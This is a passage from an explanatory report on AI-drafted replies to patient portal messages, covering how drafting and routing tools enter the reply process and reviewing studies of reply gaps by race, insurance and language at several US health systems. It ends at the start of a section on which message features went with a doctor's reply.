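# Do AI-drafted replies to patient messages narrow or inherit disparities in care?

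## How a patient message is answered and where the AI draft enters

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients see their medical records and write to their care team. Nearly 90% of health systems in the United States offer one, according to Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. Patients use portals to ask about symptoms, request refills and follow up on test results. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that the average active patient wrote 0.99 messages in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025. The figures come from researchers at NYU Langone Health, who counted messages in a pooled database of records from Epic, the country's largest vendor of electronic health records. Office visits per patient also rose, from 2.37 to 2.77, so the messages have added to clinics' work rather than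 replaced visits.

In the first quarter of 2025, 30% of active patients sent at least one message. The share was 36.7% in the least socially vulnerable quartile of the population and 25.2% in the most vulnerable quartile. Some inequality therefore exists before anyone replies, and a tool that drafts replies cannot help patients who never send a message.

To cope with the volume, many health systems now have a large language model (text-generating software like that behind ChatGPT) draft the reply. A clinician or staff member can then send, edit or ignore the draft. In a survey of 120 US health systems by the firm Eliciting Insights, 36% used such drafts. *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) reports 80% growth over one year, which implies a share of about 20% the year before. The sample is small, and a system presumably counts as a user even if only some of its clinics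 have the tool. Individual use is lower. The American Medical Association (AMA) found that 19% of physicians drafted portal replies with AI in 2026, up from 9% in 2024. The much higher figure sometimes cited, that more than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI, covers every AI tool the company sells.

Replies already differ by the patient's race, insurance and language. Whether AI drafts change that depends a good deal on where they enter the process of answering a message.

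### One message, from the portal to a reply

In an invented example, a patient starts a new blood pressure pill on Monday. On Thursday evening she opens the portal, chooses the option for medical advice, and writes to the doctor who prescribed the pill. She says she has felt dizzy since Tuesday, mostly when she stands up, and asks whether she should keep taking the pill. Her message and every reply and follow-up attached to it form a message thread.

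"The doctor" here means the physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant to whom the patient addressed the message, who is often not the first person to read it. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, patients address a message to one clinician, but other clinicians and office staff may have permission to view and answer it, according to *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*. Most practices collect messages in a shared pool, according to *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race* (Tang, Mishuris and colleagues, 2024). A nurse then answers each message or forwards it to someone else, a step known as triage. In some clinics, a medical assistant or other staff member does this.

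Emory Healthcare in Georgia receives about 8,000 requests for medical advice a day, and each of its departments has one clinical and one administrative pool. In one neurology clinic's clinical pool, a message changed hands about ten times on average in July 2025, according to *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*, a presentation by an Emory nursing director (Snider, 2026).

On Friday morning a nurse opens the message about dizziness. She might answer it herself, advising the patient to stand up slowly and asking for home blood pressure readings. She might forward it to the doctor, who replies that afternoon or on Monday, or tells the nurse what to write. Or she might call the patient. Emory's policy requires staff to try calling when a message mentions symptoms that need further investigation. Only if they cannot reach the patient do they send a brief reply asking her to call back or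 take appropriate emergency action. These calls complicate any count of replies, because a patient who received no written answer may have talked with a nurse for ten minutes.

### How the software produces a draft

Drafting can begin as soon as the message reaches the pool, before anyone has opened it. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of Epic's tool that Stanford piloted in 2023. One language model classified the message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each type had its own prompt, the written instructions that a model receives. The software added the patient's message, the last clinic note and selected data from the record, such as name, age, department and allergies, to that prompt. A second, stronger model then wrote the draft reply. The responder saw the message and the draft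 together and could start with either the draft or a blank reply.

A Dutch hospital used the same design, and its record data included the medication list and future appointments. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) explains that clinicians there had to review a draft before sending it. WashU in St. Louis, whose medical school shares an Epic system with BJC HealthCare, applies the same rule to its outpatient clinics.

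The dizziness message would probably fall under medications. The draft's usefulness then depends heavily on the patient's record. If the last clinic note lists the new pill and includes a comment that dizziness is common in the first week, the model can repeat this and tie it to the patient's own treatment. If the note is a year old, the model can draw only on general knowledge about blood pressure pills. Two patients with the same complaint could get drafts of quite different value solely because their records differ.

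Some evidence suggests that the choice of record data affects the quality of drafts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages to the Mayo Clinic's radiation oncology department with drafts from two systems that the clinic ran itself. Epic's drafts relied on the vendor's prompts and selected patient data. In the clinic's own systems, one model searched the records for relevant information and another then wrote the reply. Six clinicians, who did not know which system wrote each draft, rated the overall quality of Epic's drafts at an average of 2.95 out of 5 and the others at 4.27 and 4.39. As messages got harder, completeness fell significantly more steeply for Epic's drafts. The systems differed in language model as well as retrieval method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect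 of better retrieval. It also covered only messages that called for clinical judgment, in a single specialty.

Each hospital's instructions also shape the draft. Emory originally instructed the model to keep explanations of symptoms very brief and to leave a marked blank for the clinician to fill. In April 2026, after an upgrade to a newer model, drafts began to include warnings in case symptoms worsened, so Emory's team told the model not to give precautionary emergency advice unless the prompt explicitly asks for it. A draft about dizziness might therefore mention when to seek urgent care at one hospital and omit it at another, even if both use the same vendor's software.

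None of these steps determines who opens the message. The usual drafting tool helps a person who has already opened the thread, and a draft can sit in a pool indefinitely without anyone sending a reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a large health system in New York City where the software generated drafts for all messages, including the 80% that received no response. Many of those may not have needed one, such as a thank-you or a question that someone settled by phone.

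Drafts can also affect who replies indirectly. A nurse who would have forwarded the dizziness message may decide to answer it herself if she has a competent draft. In the AMA's *Never terse, always on*, a physician says that with drafts that draw on the chart, staff can handle "the vast majority" of patient comments, and only questions beyond a nurse's level go to the physician. If that holds widely, drafting moves work away from the clinicians patients meant to reach, even though no software has assigned it.

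### Software that sorts and routes

By 2026, some health systems had added tools that affect who sees a message or when. These tools are separate from drafting, though hospitals often install them together.

At Emory, one model labels about 3% of medical advice requests as urgent. A second model assigns each request to one or more of 16 categories, which also determine the instructions in the drafting prompt. The system then sends administrative messages to the administrative pool without a nurse's involvement. At Duke University's endocrinology division, a language model labels each message before the triage nurses open it, and they can sort the pool by label, according to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute. As of February 2026, the nurses still forwarded messages themselves, while the team worked with Epic on automatic routing for simple requests.

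Both institutions report handling messages faster, but neither had a comparison group. Emory's figures show how hard such claims are to interpret. Snider credits drafts and routing with cutting the average duration of a message from 6.55 days to 2.54. But the average had already fallen to 3.13 days by December 2024, before automatic routing began, and Emory had also centralized its primary care messages and enforced new refill procedures that year. Over the following year, the share of requests that staff completed within 24 hours dropped from 87.7% to 80.2%, while volume grew by about a quarter. In one neurology clinic, the 24-hour share rose in the administrative pool after routing started but fell from 75% to 64% in the clinical pool. Snider attributes the fall to easy messages leaving the clinical pool, since those that remained often needed a phone call. This is plausible, and it means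 a pool's average can worsen without any patient waiting longer.

Other products enter the process even earlier. Vanderbilt Health has a tool that uses the health system's own triage protocols to ask patients follow-up questions. Epic's Ask Emmie, a chatbot inside the portal, answers patients' health questions itself, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*. A patient who gets an answer there may not send a message.

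Routing can narrow or widen disparities more directly than drafting can. If a model underestimates the urgency of certain patients' messages, it could move them down the queue before a person reads them. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 366 US studies, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) include among their questions for future research whether automated triage inadvertently gives lower priority to messages from underserved patients.

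### Four outcomes and what automation can do to a gap

A response gap is a difference between patient groups in whether, by whom or how fast their messages are answered. The content of the answer can differ as well, which makes four outcomes to keep apart:

- **Any reply:** whether the thread receives at least one answer from the care team.
- **Who replies:** the intended clinician, another clinician, a nurse or other staff.
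- **How fast:** the hours to the first reply, or the share of threads with a reply within, say, one business day.
- **What the reply says:** whether it is correct, complete and understandable, and whether it deals with this patient's question.

Groups can be equal on one of these outcomes and unequal on another. At Boston Medical Center, Tang and colleagues found only small differences between racial and ethnic groups in whether a thread got any reply, but Black patients were about 4 percentage points less likely than comparable White patients to get a reply from an attending physician. The researchers had no access to the text of the messages, so they could not measure the fourth outcome, content. Content is the hardest of the four to measure because somebody has to read and judge the replies. Length is easy to count. For example, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records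 and Physicians' Electronic Communication* shows a 103-word draft about elbow pain next to the 59-word reply that the physician sent.

A reply can be better for the patient on one measure and worse on another. For someone with dizziness, a sound answer from a nurse on Friday morning is probably better than a doctor's answer on Monday. A difference between groups in who replies suggests that one group's messages may be getting lower priority, but we need evidence about the speed and content of the replies to tell whether that group is worse off.

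Automation can reduce a gap, reproduce it or hide it. It reduces a gap when the groups' results move closer together on the outcomes that matter. It reproduces a gap when the difference persists, even if everyone's results improve. (If the difference grows, the old gap is still there with more on top.) It hides a gap when the outcome that the health system measures becomes equal while another stays unequal. The figures below are invented, for two groups of patients, A and B:

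| | Reply within one business day, A / B | Gap in points | Reply from intended clinician, A / B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | 70% / 62% | 8 | 32% / 26% | 6 |
| Reduced | 76% / 74% | 2 | 33% / 31% | 2 |
| Reproduced | 78% / 70% | 8 | 32% / 26% | 6 |
| Hidden | 78% / 78% | 0 | 32% / 26% | 6 |

Drafts can easily hide a gap in care behind equal response times. Suppose nurses already answer more of group B's messages, and drafts make nurses quicker. Group B's replies speed up and the difference in response time disappears, so a manager who tracks only response time sees a success, even though group B's patients still reach their own doctors less often. Equal response times could also hide a gap in content, if one group's replies were mostly generic text that nobody had adapted to the patient.

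An overall average can hide even more of the differences between groups. WashU reports that about 95% of patient messages now get an answer within half a day, but that figure doesn't show which patients sent the other 5%. A gap can also close only because the higher group's figure falls. If drafts let staff handle nearly all messages, group A's share of replies from the intended clinician might fall from 32% to 26%, the same as group B's. The gap would then be zero, but no one in group B would be better off, so each group's figure needs to appear beside the difference.

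## Response gaps by race, insurance and language before AI drafting

Two Boston studies describe in detail how replies differed between groups of patients before AI drafting. Both use messages from 2021, two years before Stanford piloted Epic's drafts, so they provide a baseline that the software could not have affected. But the pandemic was still disrupting clinics that year, and patients and staff may use messages differently now.

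### Who answered at Boston Medical Center

Boston Medical Center is the largest safety-net health care organization in New England, meaning that it mainly serves people with low incomes or public insurance. Half of its patients have incomes at or below the federal poverty level, and 30% speak a primary language other than English. Tang and colleagues began with 39,043 Asian, Black, Hispanic and White adults who had a primary care visit there in 2020. Between January 1 and November 24, 2021, 10,686 of these patients started 57,704 threads asking for medical advice. The researchers recorded whether anyone on the care team replied to each thread, and what kind of staff did so. (An attending physician has finished training, unlike a resident.)

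| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,252 | 21,600 | 7,185 | 2,006 |
| Threads per patient | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Threads with any reply | 64.2% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Threads with a reply from an attending physician | 22.7% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| Threads with a reply from a registered nurse | 27.5% | 34.1% | 32.2% | 32.1% |

White patients were slightly less likely than other patients to get any reply, but Black patients were 6.0 percentage points less likely than White patients to get one from an attending physician. This raw gap could have causes other than bias. Black patients in the sample were older and had more chronic conditions (an average of 4.1, compared with 3.0 for White patients), and they may have written to different departments or at different times of day.

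To allow for this, the researchers used a regression model to compare threads that went to the same department at similar times. The model also accounted for the patient's age, sex, number of chronic conditions, insurer, zip code, usual primary care clinician and whether they preferred English. After these adjustments, Black patients were still 3.95 percentage points less likely than White patients to get a reply from an attending (95% confidence interval 2.57 to 5.34), or 17.4% less likely in relative terms. The adjustments therefore explain about a third of the raw gap in attending replies. Black patients were also 3.01 points more likely to get a reply from a registered nurse. The adjusted difference in attending replies was 2.32 points for Hispanic patients and 2.11 points for Asian patients, though the confidence interval for Asian patients included zero.

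The result hardly changed when the researchers also controlled for the type of phone, whether the message had an attachment, the patient's visits before and after the message, and how much the patient had used messaging the year before. The gap was smaller among patients with depression and among those with five or more primary care visits in 2020. Staff may have known these patients better, but the study did not test whether this explains the smaller gap.

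In nearly all departments a triage nurse saw the message first, so Tang and colleagues infer that nurses forwarded fewer of Black patients' messages to physicians. The inference is reasonable, since Black patients received fewer replies from physicians and more from nurses, but the data don't include which messages nurses forwarded. The researchers also didn't have the message text, so they couldn't tell whether the groups were asking for the same things.

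The researchers consider Boston Medical Center an especially good place to study race because its patients have relatively similar incomes and education across races. But 57.0% of White patients lived in zip codes in the top fifth by income, compared with 33.7% of Black patients. The model compared patients within the same zip code, which accounts for neighborhood differences, but a patient's own income and education could still affect the results.

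### How much comes from sending more messages

White patients made up 21.1% of the sample but received 46.3% of the attending replies, counting each answered thread once. Most of this 25.2-point gap, 18.8 points, comes from White patients sending more threads. They sent 39.9% of the threads and would have received the same share of replies if attendings had answered every group's threads at the same rate. The other 6.4 points come from a higher reply rate per thread.

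For every 100 White patients, there were 279 threads, and attendings replied to 63 of them. For every 100 Black patients, there were 107 threads, and attendings replied to 18. If Black patients had written as often as White patients but kept their own reply rate, attendings would have replied to 46 threads per 100 Black patients. If Black patients had instead written as often as they did but received replies at the same rate as White patients, that number would have risen only to about 24.

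These are averages across a sample in which almost three quarters of patients sent no messages during the study period, while some sent dozens.

### Who writes at all

The same pattern appears across the city at Mass General Brigham, a much larger and wealthier system with two academic medical centers, seven community hospitals and hundreds of outpatient practices in eastern Massachusetts. In *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 795,170 adults who had a primary care visit there in 2021. That year, 43.0% of them messaged their primary care team.

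The largest gap was by preferred language. Of patients registered as preferring English, 44.4% wrote at least once, compared with 17.1% of those registered as preferring Spanish. By race and ethnicity, the share was 44.4% for White and Asian patients, 35.4% for Black patients and 33.1% for Hispanic patients. By insurance, it was 45.5% for patients with commercial coverage, 36.7% for those with Medicaid (the public program for people with low incomes) and 28.7% for those with both Medicaid and Medicare (the federal program mainly for people over 65).

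For every 100 English-preferring patients with a visit, there were about 166 message threads, 113 of which got a reply within one business day. For every 100 Spanish-preferring patients, there were 53 threads and 31 such replies. If the clinics had answered Spanish-preferring patients as promptly as everyone else, the 31 would have risen to 36, still less than a third of the number for English-preferring patients, so a drafting tool that closed the response gap entirely would leave most of this difference in place.

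More recent data from elsewhere suggest that the gap in sending messages has persisted. Shenoy, Pean and colleagues (2026), in *Providing Beyond Clinic Hours*, studied a pediatric orthopaedic practice at one academic hospital from August 2023 to June 2025. After adjustment for other characteristics, Spanish-speaking families had 0.21 times the odds of English-speaking families of sending a message. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not mean they were 79% less likely to write.) The unadjusted figures from Mass General Brigham give a similar odds ratio, about 0.26. In the orthopaedic practice, the ratio was 0.54 for Black families compared with White families, and 0.69 for Hispanic families compared with non-Hispanic families.

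*Examining Whether Patient Portal and Video Visit Use Differs by Race* covers adults aged 65 to 85 in an integrated health system in 2019 and 2020. In that group, 80% of White adults and 54% of Black adults had sent a secure message. After adjustment for age and sex, Chinese adults were 6% less likely than White adults to have sent one, Filipino adults 26% less likely and Korean adults 24% less likely. The single "Asian" category in the Boston studies could therefore average together groups with quite different experiences.

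Some people never get a portal account. In a 2022 national survey, 81% of White respondents said a provider had offered them access to a portal, compared with 73% of Black and 62% of Hispanic respondents, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *study digs into patient access to electronic health information*. Use was 70%, 60% and 57%, respectively. The federal health technology office's *How Digitization of Patient Access Empowered Patients* reports that 77% of all adults were offered online access in 2024, up from 73% in 2022, and that 65% used it.

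Language is an obstacle even for people who have been offered an account. HealthDay's *millions left out as hospital portals lack multiple language options* (2025) reports that University of Michigan researchers checked 511 hospitals in 17 states with large populations who speak limited English, and found that 29% offered portal access only in English and 60% in English and Spanish. In *Perceptions, Experiences, and Beliefs About Patient Portals Among Women*, an interview study of women with limited English, a Spanish-speaking participant said she could navigate her portal in Spanish but her test results always came in English. A Korean-speaking participant said that even people who own the right devices and know the portal exists find it intimidating.

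Health systems can improve access to patient portals without a language model. *Automatic Enrollment in Patient Portal Systems Mitigates the Digital Divide in Healthcare* followed patients after a health system began enrolling them by default. Portal activation initially jumped by broadly similar amounts in most groups. Over time, it then rose 3.5-fold among Latinx patients and 3.2-fold among Black patients, compared with 1.2-fold among White patients. Patients with an active account may still not message a doctor, so this result does not show that the gap in messages also shrank.

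### Replies within one business day at Mass General Brigham

The 341,836 patients who wrote to their primary care teams started 1,270,662 threads, addressed to 1,113 physicians. Clinic staff usually screened the messages first. Rotenstein and colleagues compared how often each group got a reply from anyone on the team within one business day, then repeated the comparison with more factors added to the model each time. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with the second group in each row as the reference.

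| Groups compared | Reply within one business day | Raw gap | With patient factors, zip code and time | With clinic added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black / White | 65.7% / 68.5% | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Hispanic / White | 63.9% / 68.5% | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Medicare / commercial | 66.8% / 70.0% | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Medicaid / commercial | 65.2% / 70.0% | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Dual-eligible / commercial | 60.9% / 70.0% | 9.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
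| Spanish-preferring / English-preferring | 58.0% / 68.4% | 10.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

Asian patients were slightly more likely than White patients to get a reply within a day (69.9%), but this difference disappeared after adjustment. All the gaps in the last column are statistically significant, though with more than a million threads, even a small difference would be. The adjusted gap of 1.1 points for Black and Hispanic patients is about one thread in 90.

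Spanish-preferring patients had the widest raw gap, but they wrote few threads. If they had received replies within a day as often as English-preferring patients did, about 1,240 more threads would have been answered that quickly. For Medicaid and dual-eligible patients, matching the rate for commercially insured patients would have added about 10,900. A health system that looked only at the size of each gap could overlook the larger number of delayed replies among Medicaid and dual-eligible patients.

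The adjusted columns come from a model that includes race, insurance and language together, so the 1.1-point gap for Hispanic patients is the part that insurance and language don't account for. For a Hispanic patient with Medicaid who prefers Spanish, the estimated gaps add up to 8.4 points, compared with a White, commercially insured patient at the same clinic who prefers English. This sum assumes that the three disadvantages neither amplify nor offset each other, which the study did not examine.

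Replies from the patient's own primary care clinician followed the same order. In unadjusted figures, these clinicians replied to 33.4% of threads from White patients, 29.0% from Black patients and 26.0% from Hispanic patients. They replied to 33.0% of threads from English-preferring patients and 25.4% from Spanish-preferring patients.

### What the clinic explains

The last column of the table compares patients within the same clinic, because overall response rates can differ between groups even when each clinic treats all of its patients alike. In an invented example, one clinic answers 75% of messages within a day and another answers 55%, regardless of the patient's language. If 80% of English-preferring patients' messages go to the faster clinic but only 40% of Spanish-preferring patients' messages do, the overall rates are 71% and 63%, an 8-point gap even though there is no gap within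 either clinic.

Part of the gap seems to come from differences between clinics. After the earlier adjustments, adding the clinic to the model reduced the remaining gap for Hispanic patients from 2.4 points to 1.1, and the gap for Spanish-speaking patients from 5.7 to 4.1. Rotenstein and colleagues conclude that the clinics these patients use were probably less able to answer quickly, perhaps because they had fewer staff, prioritized in-person visits, or lacked ready help with translation. They inferred this from the narrower gaps, as the study had no data on staffing or budgets.

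Differences between clinics explain the ethnicity and language gaps much better than the insurance gaps. Adding the clinic to the model reduced the Medicaid gap only from 3.5 points to 3.2, and the dual-eligible gap from 5.3 to 4.9. These patients got slower service than commercially insured patients at the same clinics. The clinic may matter somewhat more than these figures suggest, because people often go to a clinic near home and the model had already adjusted for zip code. But its effect would have to be much larger to explain the whole insurance gap.

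The first adjustment to the raw gap accounts together for the patient's age, illnesses and other characteristics, zip code, and the day of the year and hour at which the message arrived. Timing could matter if, as the researchers suggest, Medicaid patients have less chance to write during office hours and send more of their messages at night or on weekends. The published figures do not show how much of the reduction in the gap comes from timing alone.

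Message topic does not seem to explain the remaining gaps. The researchers used software to sort the threads into 20 topics by the words in the first message, and adding topic to the model changed the estimates very little. These topics are crude, though, because two messages about the same medication can still differ in urgency, tone and clarity, which could affect how a triage nurse reads them.

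Adjusting the gap helps to locate a cause, but patients experience the raw gap. A Spanish-preferring patient who waits three days for a reply is no better off because everyone else at the clinic waits too. If part of the gap lies between clinics, the effect of AI drafts will depend on which clinics get the tool and have the staff to use it. Giving it first to clinics that already answer quickly could widen the gap, even if the drafts were equally good for everyone.

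### A lower chance of a prompt reply with a shorter average wait

In the Mass General Brigham model that includes the clinic, Hispanic patients were 1.1 percentage points less likely than White patients to get a reply within one business day, yet their average time to a first reply was 61 minutes shorter (95% confidence interval 20 to 102 minutes).

The two measures cover different threads. The one-day share counts every thread, so a message that never gets an answer lowers it. Reply time is the interval between the patient's first message and the team's first response, so it exists only for answered threads. Suppose that a clinic receives 100 threads from each of two groups:

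- **Group A:** staff answer 70 threads after 4 hours and 20 after 60 hours, and 10 get no reply.
- **Group B:** staff answer 66 threads after 4 hours and 10 after 60 hours, and 24 get no reply.

Group B is less likely than group A to get a reply within a day. Its average reply time is still shorter, at 11.4 hours against 16.4, because the average leaves out patients who never got a reply.

Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The longest waits strongly affect an average, whereas the one-day share treats a reply after two days the same as one after ten. (The researchers capped response times at 17,065 minutes, almost 12 days.) If Hispanic patients had slightly more replies that took over a day but fewer that took many days, their average wait could fall along with their one-day share. Nurses and other staff may also answer sooner than physicians do, and Hispanic patients heard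 from their own clinician less often. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

It is also unclear which answered threads the timings cover. According to the article, 128,645 of White patients' threads, or 25.3% of the total, had a reply in under an hour. That implies about 508,000 timed threads, but White patients got a reply within one business day on 743,161 threads.

Before any adjustment, Hispanic patients waited a median of 4.9 hours and White patients 3.8. The average difference nearly disappeared when the researchers adjusted for zip code and time, and reversed only when they also adjusted for clinic. Hispanic patients seem to have gone to slower clinics, but within those clinics the replies they did get came sooner on average than those to White patients. The two measures conflicted in the opposite direction for Asian patients, who had a slightly higher raw share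 of replies within a day than White patients but a longer median wait of 6.2 hours.

For Spanish-preferring patients, the measures all point to slower replies. Their median wait was 8.4 hours, compared with 4.0 for English-preferring patients. In the adjusted analysis that included the clinic, the difference was 79 minutes according to the article's table, with a confidence interval that just included zero, but the article's text gives 36 minutes. The evidence is stronger that Spanish-preferring patients were less likely to get a reply within a day.

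### Evidence from other analyses

A third health system shows a similar pattern by race and insurance. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) studied 38,060 patients who exchanged 495,531 messages with the teams of 184 primary care physicians, also in 2021. Black patients, Medicaid patients and dual-eligible patients were less likely to get a reply within three business days, according to the conference summary in AMIA's *Inbox and Asynchronous Care* (2026). The summary does not include the sizes of these gaps or any results by language.

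The UCSF team also found that Medicaid and dual-eligible patients were more likely to have a visit after sending a message. Clinics may have asked these patients to come in instead of writing back, in which case counting only written replies would overstate how often they went without help. Or some patients may have come in because nobody had answered. Rotenstein and colleagues tested the first possibility at Mass General Brigham by counting a telephone or in-person encounter with the same clinic as a response. The differences between groups stayed much the same.

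A later analysis of 3.6 million messages, which mainly examined how writing style affects triage, also found a gap in who replies. Black patients had an 11.6% relative decrease in replies from the intended clinician after adjustment, according to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026).

These analyses agree fairly well on direction, but they are not fully independent. Mitchell Tang is lead author on the Boston Medical Center study and co-wrote the Mass General Brigham and UCSF studies, and Columbia Public Health describes the writing-style study as his work too. The three health systems named are all academic institutions in Boston or San Francisco. A replication by other researchers in a community or rural system would be more informative than another large sample of the same kind.

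### Whether a nurse's reply is worse

A sensible objection to the comparison is that a nurse may be the right person to answer, as with the invented message about dizziness. Tang and colleagues accept this. They knew of no earlier research comparing the benefits of replies from physicians and nurses, or showing which messages most need a physician.

The closest evidence comes from *Patient and Clinician Characteristics Associated With Secure Message Content* (Heisey-Grove, Rathert and colleagues, 2021), which classified 18,309 messages from 2017 between 1,031 patients with diabetes or hypertension and the staff of a large urban medical center. Patients sent 56% of their messages to physicians, but physicians wrote only 29% of the staff's messages. Compared with physicians, registered nurses had 1.61 times the odds of deferring an answer, for example by referring the patient to someone else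 or waiting for more information, but also 1.66 times the odds of explaining what to expect from a procedure or treatment. Nurse practitioners, who have more advanced training than registered nurses, had 2.74 times physicians' odds of giving medical guidance.

These findings do not support a ranking. The odds describe whether a staff member sent that kind of content at least once during the year, so they provide little evidence about the quality of a typical reply. The researchers also did not match each answer to the question before it, so it is unclear whether a deferred answer was a delay for the patient or a nurse properly checking with a physician first.

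In the same study, the content of staff replies did not vary with the patient's race, and there was no sign that Black patients got less informative messages, though the classification of replies ignored tone. Content did vary with insurance. Compared with privately insured patients, publicly insured patients had about twice the odds of receiving medical guidance, and uninsured patients had about a fifth of the odds, though the latter figure is based on only 17 uninsured patients.

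The objection is therefore strong against any claim that nurses give worse answers, but weaker against the concern that staff handle similar messages differently. If two patients ask the same question and only one message reaches the doctor, something other than medical need has influenced the decision, even if both patients get a correct answer. The adjusted gap at Boston Medical Center could reflect such differences in handling, but it could also reflect differences in the questions themselves. Some patients may prefer to ask for different things, and others may not know what they can ask a doctor for through the portal.

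At Mass General Brigham, Black, Hispanic, Medicaid and Spanish-preferring patients were less likely to hear from their own clinician and also less likely to hear from anyone within a business day. If they heard from doctors less often because nurses were handling their questions efficiently, they should have been at least as likely to get a prompt reply. On the whole, then, they were not getting faster replies in place of replies from doctors. That remains possible at Boston Medical Center, where Black patients got a reply of some kind about as often as White patients.

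### Links between replies and health

Slower or missing replies could harm health, but the evidence that they do is thin. Speed matters most clearly when a treatment works only within a short period. Antiviral pills for COVID-19, for example, are authorized only for use within five days of the first symptoms. In *Use of Natural Language Processing of Patient-Initiated Electronic Health Record Messages*, Mermin-Bunnell, Zhu and colleagues (2023) identified 3,048 patients at Emory who had reported a positive COVID-19 test by message in 2022. Staff took an average of 364 minutes to first open the messages of patients who later got a prescription, compared with 490 minutes for those who did not.

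The association remained after adjustment for age, sex, White race, body weight and other illnesses. But a difference of about two hours is small compared with a five-day limit, and it seems unlikely to have decided by itself who got treated. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how ill they sounded, whether they wanted the drug, or when their symptoms began. The researchers say further work is needed to establish whether faster responses cause more patients to be treated.

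Research on chronic illness is harder to interpret. Heisey-Grove, McClelland and colleagues (2020), in *Associations Between Patient Health Outcomes and Secure Message Content*, compared changes in blood pressure and blood sugar among 1,602 patients with the messages that about half of them exchanged with clinics in 2017. Patients who received more deferred answers had larger increases in systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, as one might expect. Yet patients whose threads more often went unanswered had larger falls in blood pressure. (The abstract says this was the systolic figure, while the body of the article says the diastolic, the lower number.)

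The results don't show that leaving messages unanswered helps patients with hypertension. A clinic may not write back because it has already sent the refill to the pharmacy, and the study included only messages that staff had saved to the chart. In an earlier, very small study that the researchers cite, staff had resolved almost half of 11 unanswered messages by other means.

*Capturing the Impact of Patient Portals Based on the Quadruple Aim*, a review of portal research, describes a study in which patients who sent more than two messages and got replies to fewer than 75% of them had more hospital readmissions and emergency visits within 90 days. Some of those patients may have gone to the emergency department because their questions went unanswered. It is also likely that patients with complications wrote more often, asked questions that were harder to answer in writing, and needed hospital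 care anyway.

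## Writing style and triage as a cause of the gaps

Tang and colleagues did not have the text of the Boston Medical Center messages, so they could not tell whether Black and White patients were asking for different things or for the same things in different ways. *Care Team Response to Patient Portal Message Content and Writing Style* (JAMA Network Open, August 2026), by Mitchell Tang and four co-authors, addresses that question with a larger set of messages that includes the text. It covers 3,619,390 threads that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham from 2021 to 2023. Most of the practices used triage, according to Medical Economics.

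Someone on the care team replied to 77.5% of threads, and the intended clinician replied to 32.0%. Black patients were 1.1 percentage points less likely than White patients to get any reply and 3.7 points less likely to get one from the intended clinician. Both differences are adjusted for the patient's illnesses and earlier use of care, the time of sending, and the practice and clinician, according to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026). The gap therefore can't come from Black patients writing to clinicians who seldom answer anyone. Hispanic patients, patients who preferred a language other than English, patients with only a high school education, and Medicaid and dual-eligible patients also got fewer replies.

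HealthDay (2026) reports that Black patients sent 3.7% of the threads, or about 134,000. The gap is coincidentally also 3.7 percentage points, which across 134,000 threads amounts to a difference of about 5,000 replies from the intended clinician over three years.

### How the study separated content from style

The researchers drew a random subsample of about 990,000 English-language threads and used software to classify each message's content and measure its style. A "zero-shot" classifier, which picks from a list of topic names without training on examples sorted by people, assigned each message to one of 20 topics, such as refills or blood pressure. For style, the software recorded word count, reading level, sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is), question and exclamation marks, polite language, and how the message opened.

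A statistical decomposition then divided each gap between content and style. Such methods generally combine how much more often one group's messages have a feature with how strongly that feature is associated with getting a reply. In an invented example, 40% of group A's messages and 30% of group B's open with the doctor's name, and messages that do are 13 percentage points more likely to get a reply from the doctor. The greeting then accounts for 10% of 13 points, or 1.3 points of the gap. If both groups used the greeting equally often, it would account for none of the gap, however strongly it was associated with getting a reply.

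For each gap in replies from the intended clinician, the table shows the share explained by content and the share explained by style. The last column shows the share left after subtracting both.

| Groups compared | Style | Content | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black / White | 48.0% | 5.7% | 46.3% |
| Hispanic / White | 34.9% | below zero | more than 65.1% |
| High school / college | 60.5% | 12.7% | 26.8% |
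| Medicaid / commercial | 42.8% | 10.1% | 47.1% |

For Black patients, writing style accounts for 48.0% of the 3.7-point gap, or about 1.8 points. Content accounts for about 0.2 points, which leaves about 1.7 unexplained. These figures are approximate because the 3.7-point gap comes from all 3.6 million threads, while the shares for style and content come from the English-language subsample, where the gap may be slightly different.

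The negative figure for Hispanic patients means that they wrote somewhat more often about topics that doctors tend to answer themselves, so on content alone they should have had more replies from doctors than White patients did. Their shares are also the least certain, because the decomposition leaves out messages in other languages. Those messages were only about 1% of the total, but probably a larger part of what Hispanic patients wrote.

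The unexplained part for Black patients is nearly as large as the part associated with style. It could reflect unmeasured features, such as spelling or dialect, or differences in urgency between messages on the same topic. Staff may also react to a patient's name or to what they remember of the patient. If the same greeting helped White patients more than Black patients, this kind of decomposition would normally count the difference as unexplained. The style share is therefore a poor measure of racial bias in triage, in either direction.

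### Which features went with a reply from the doctor

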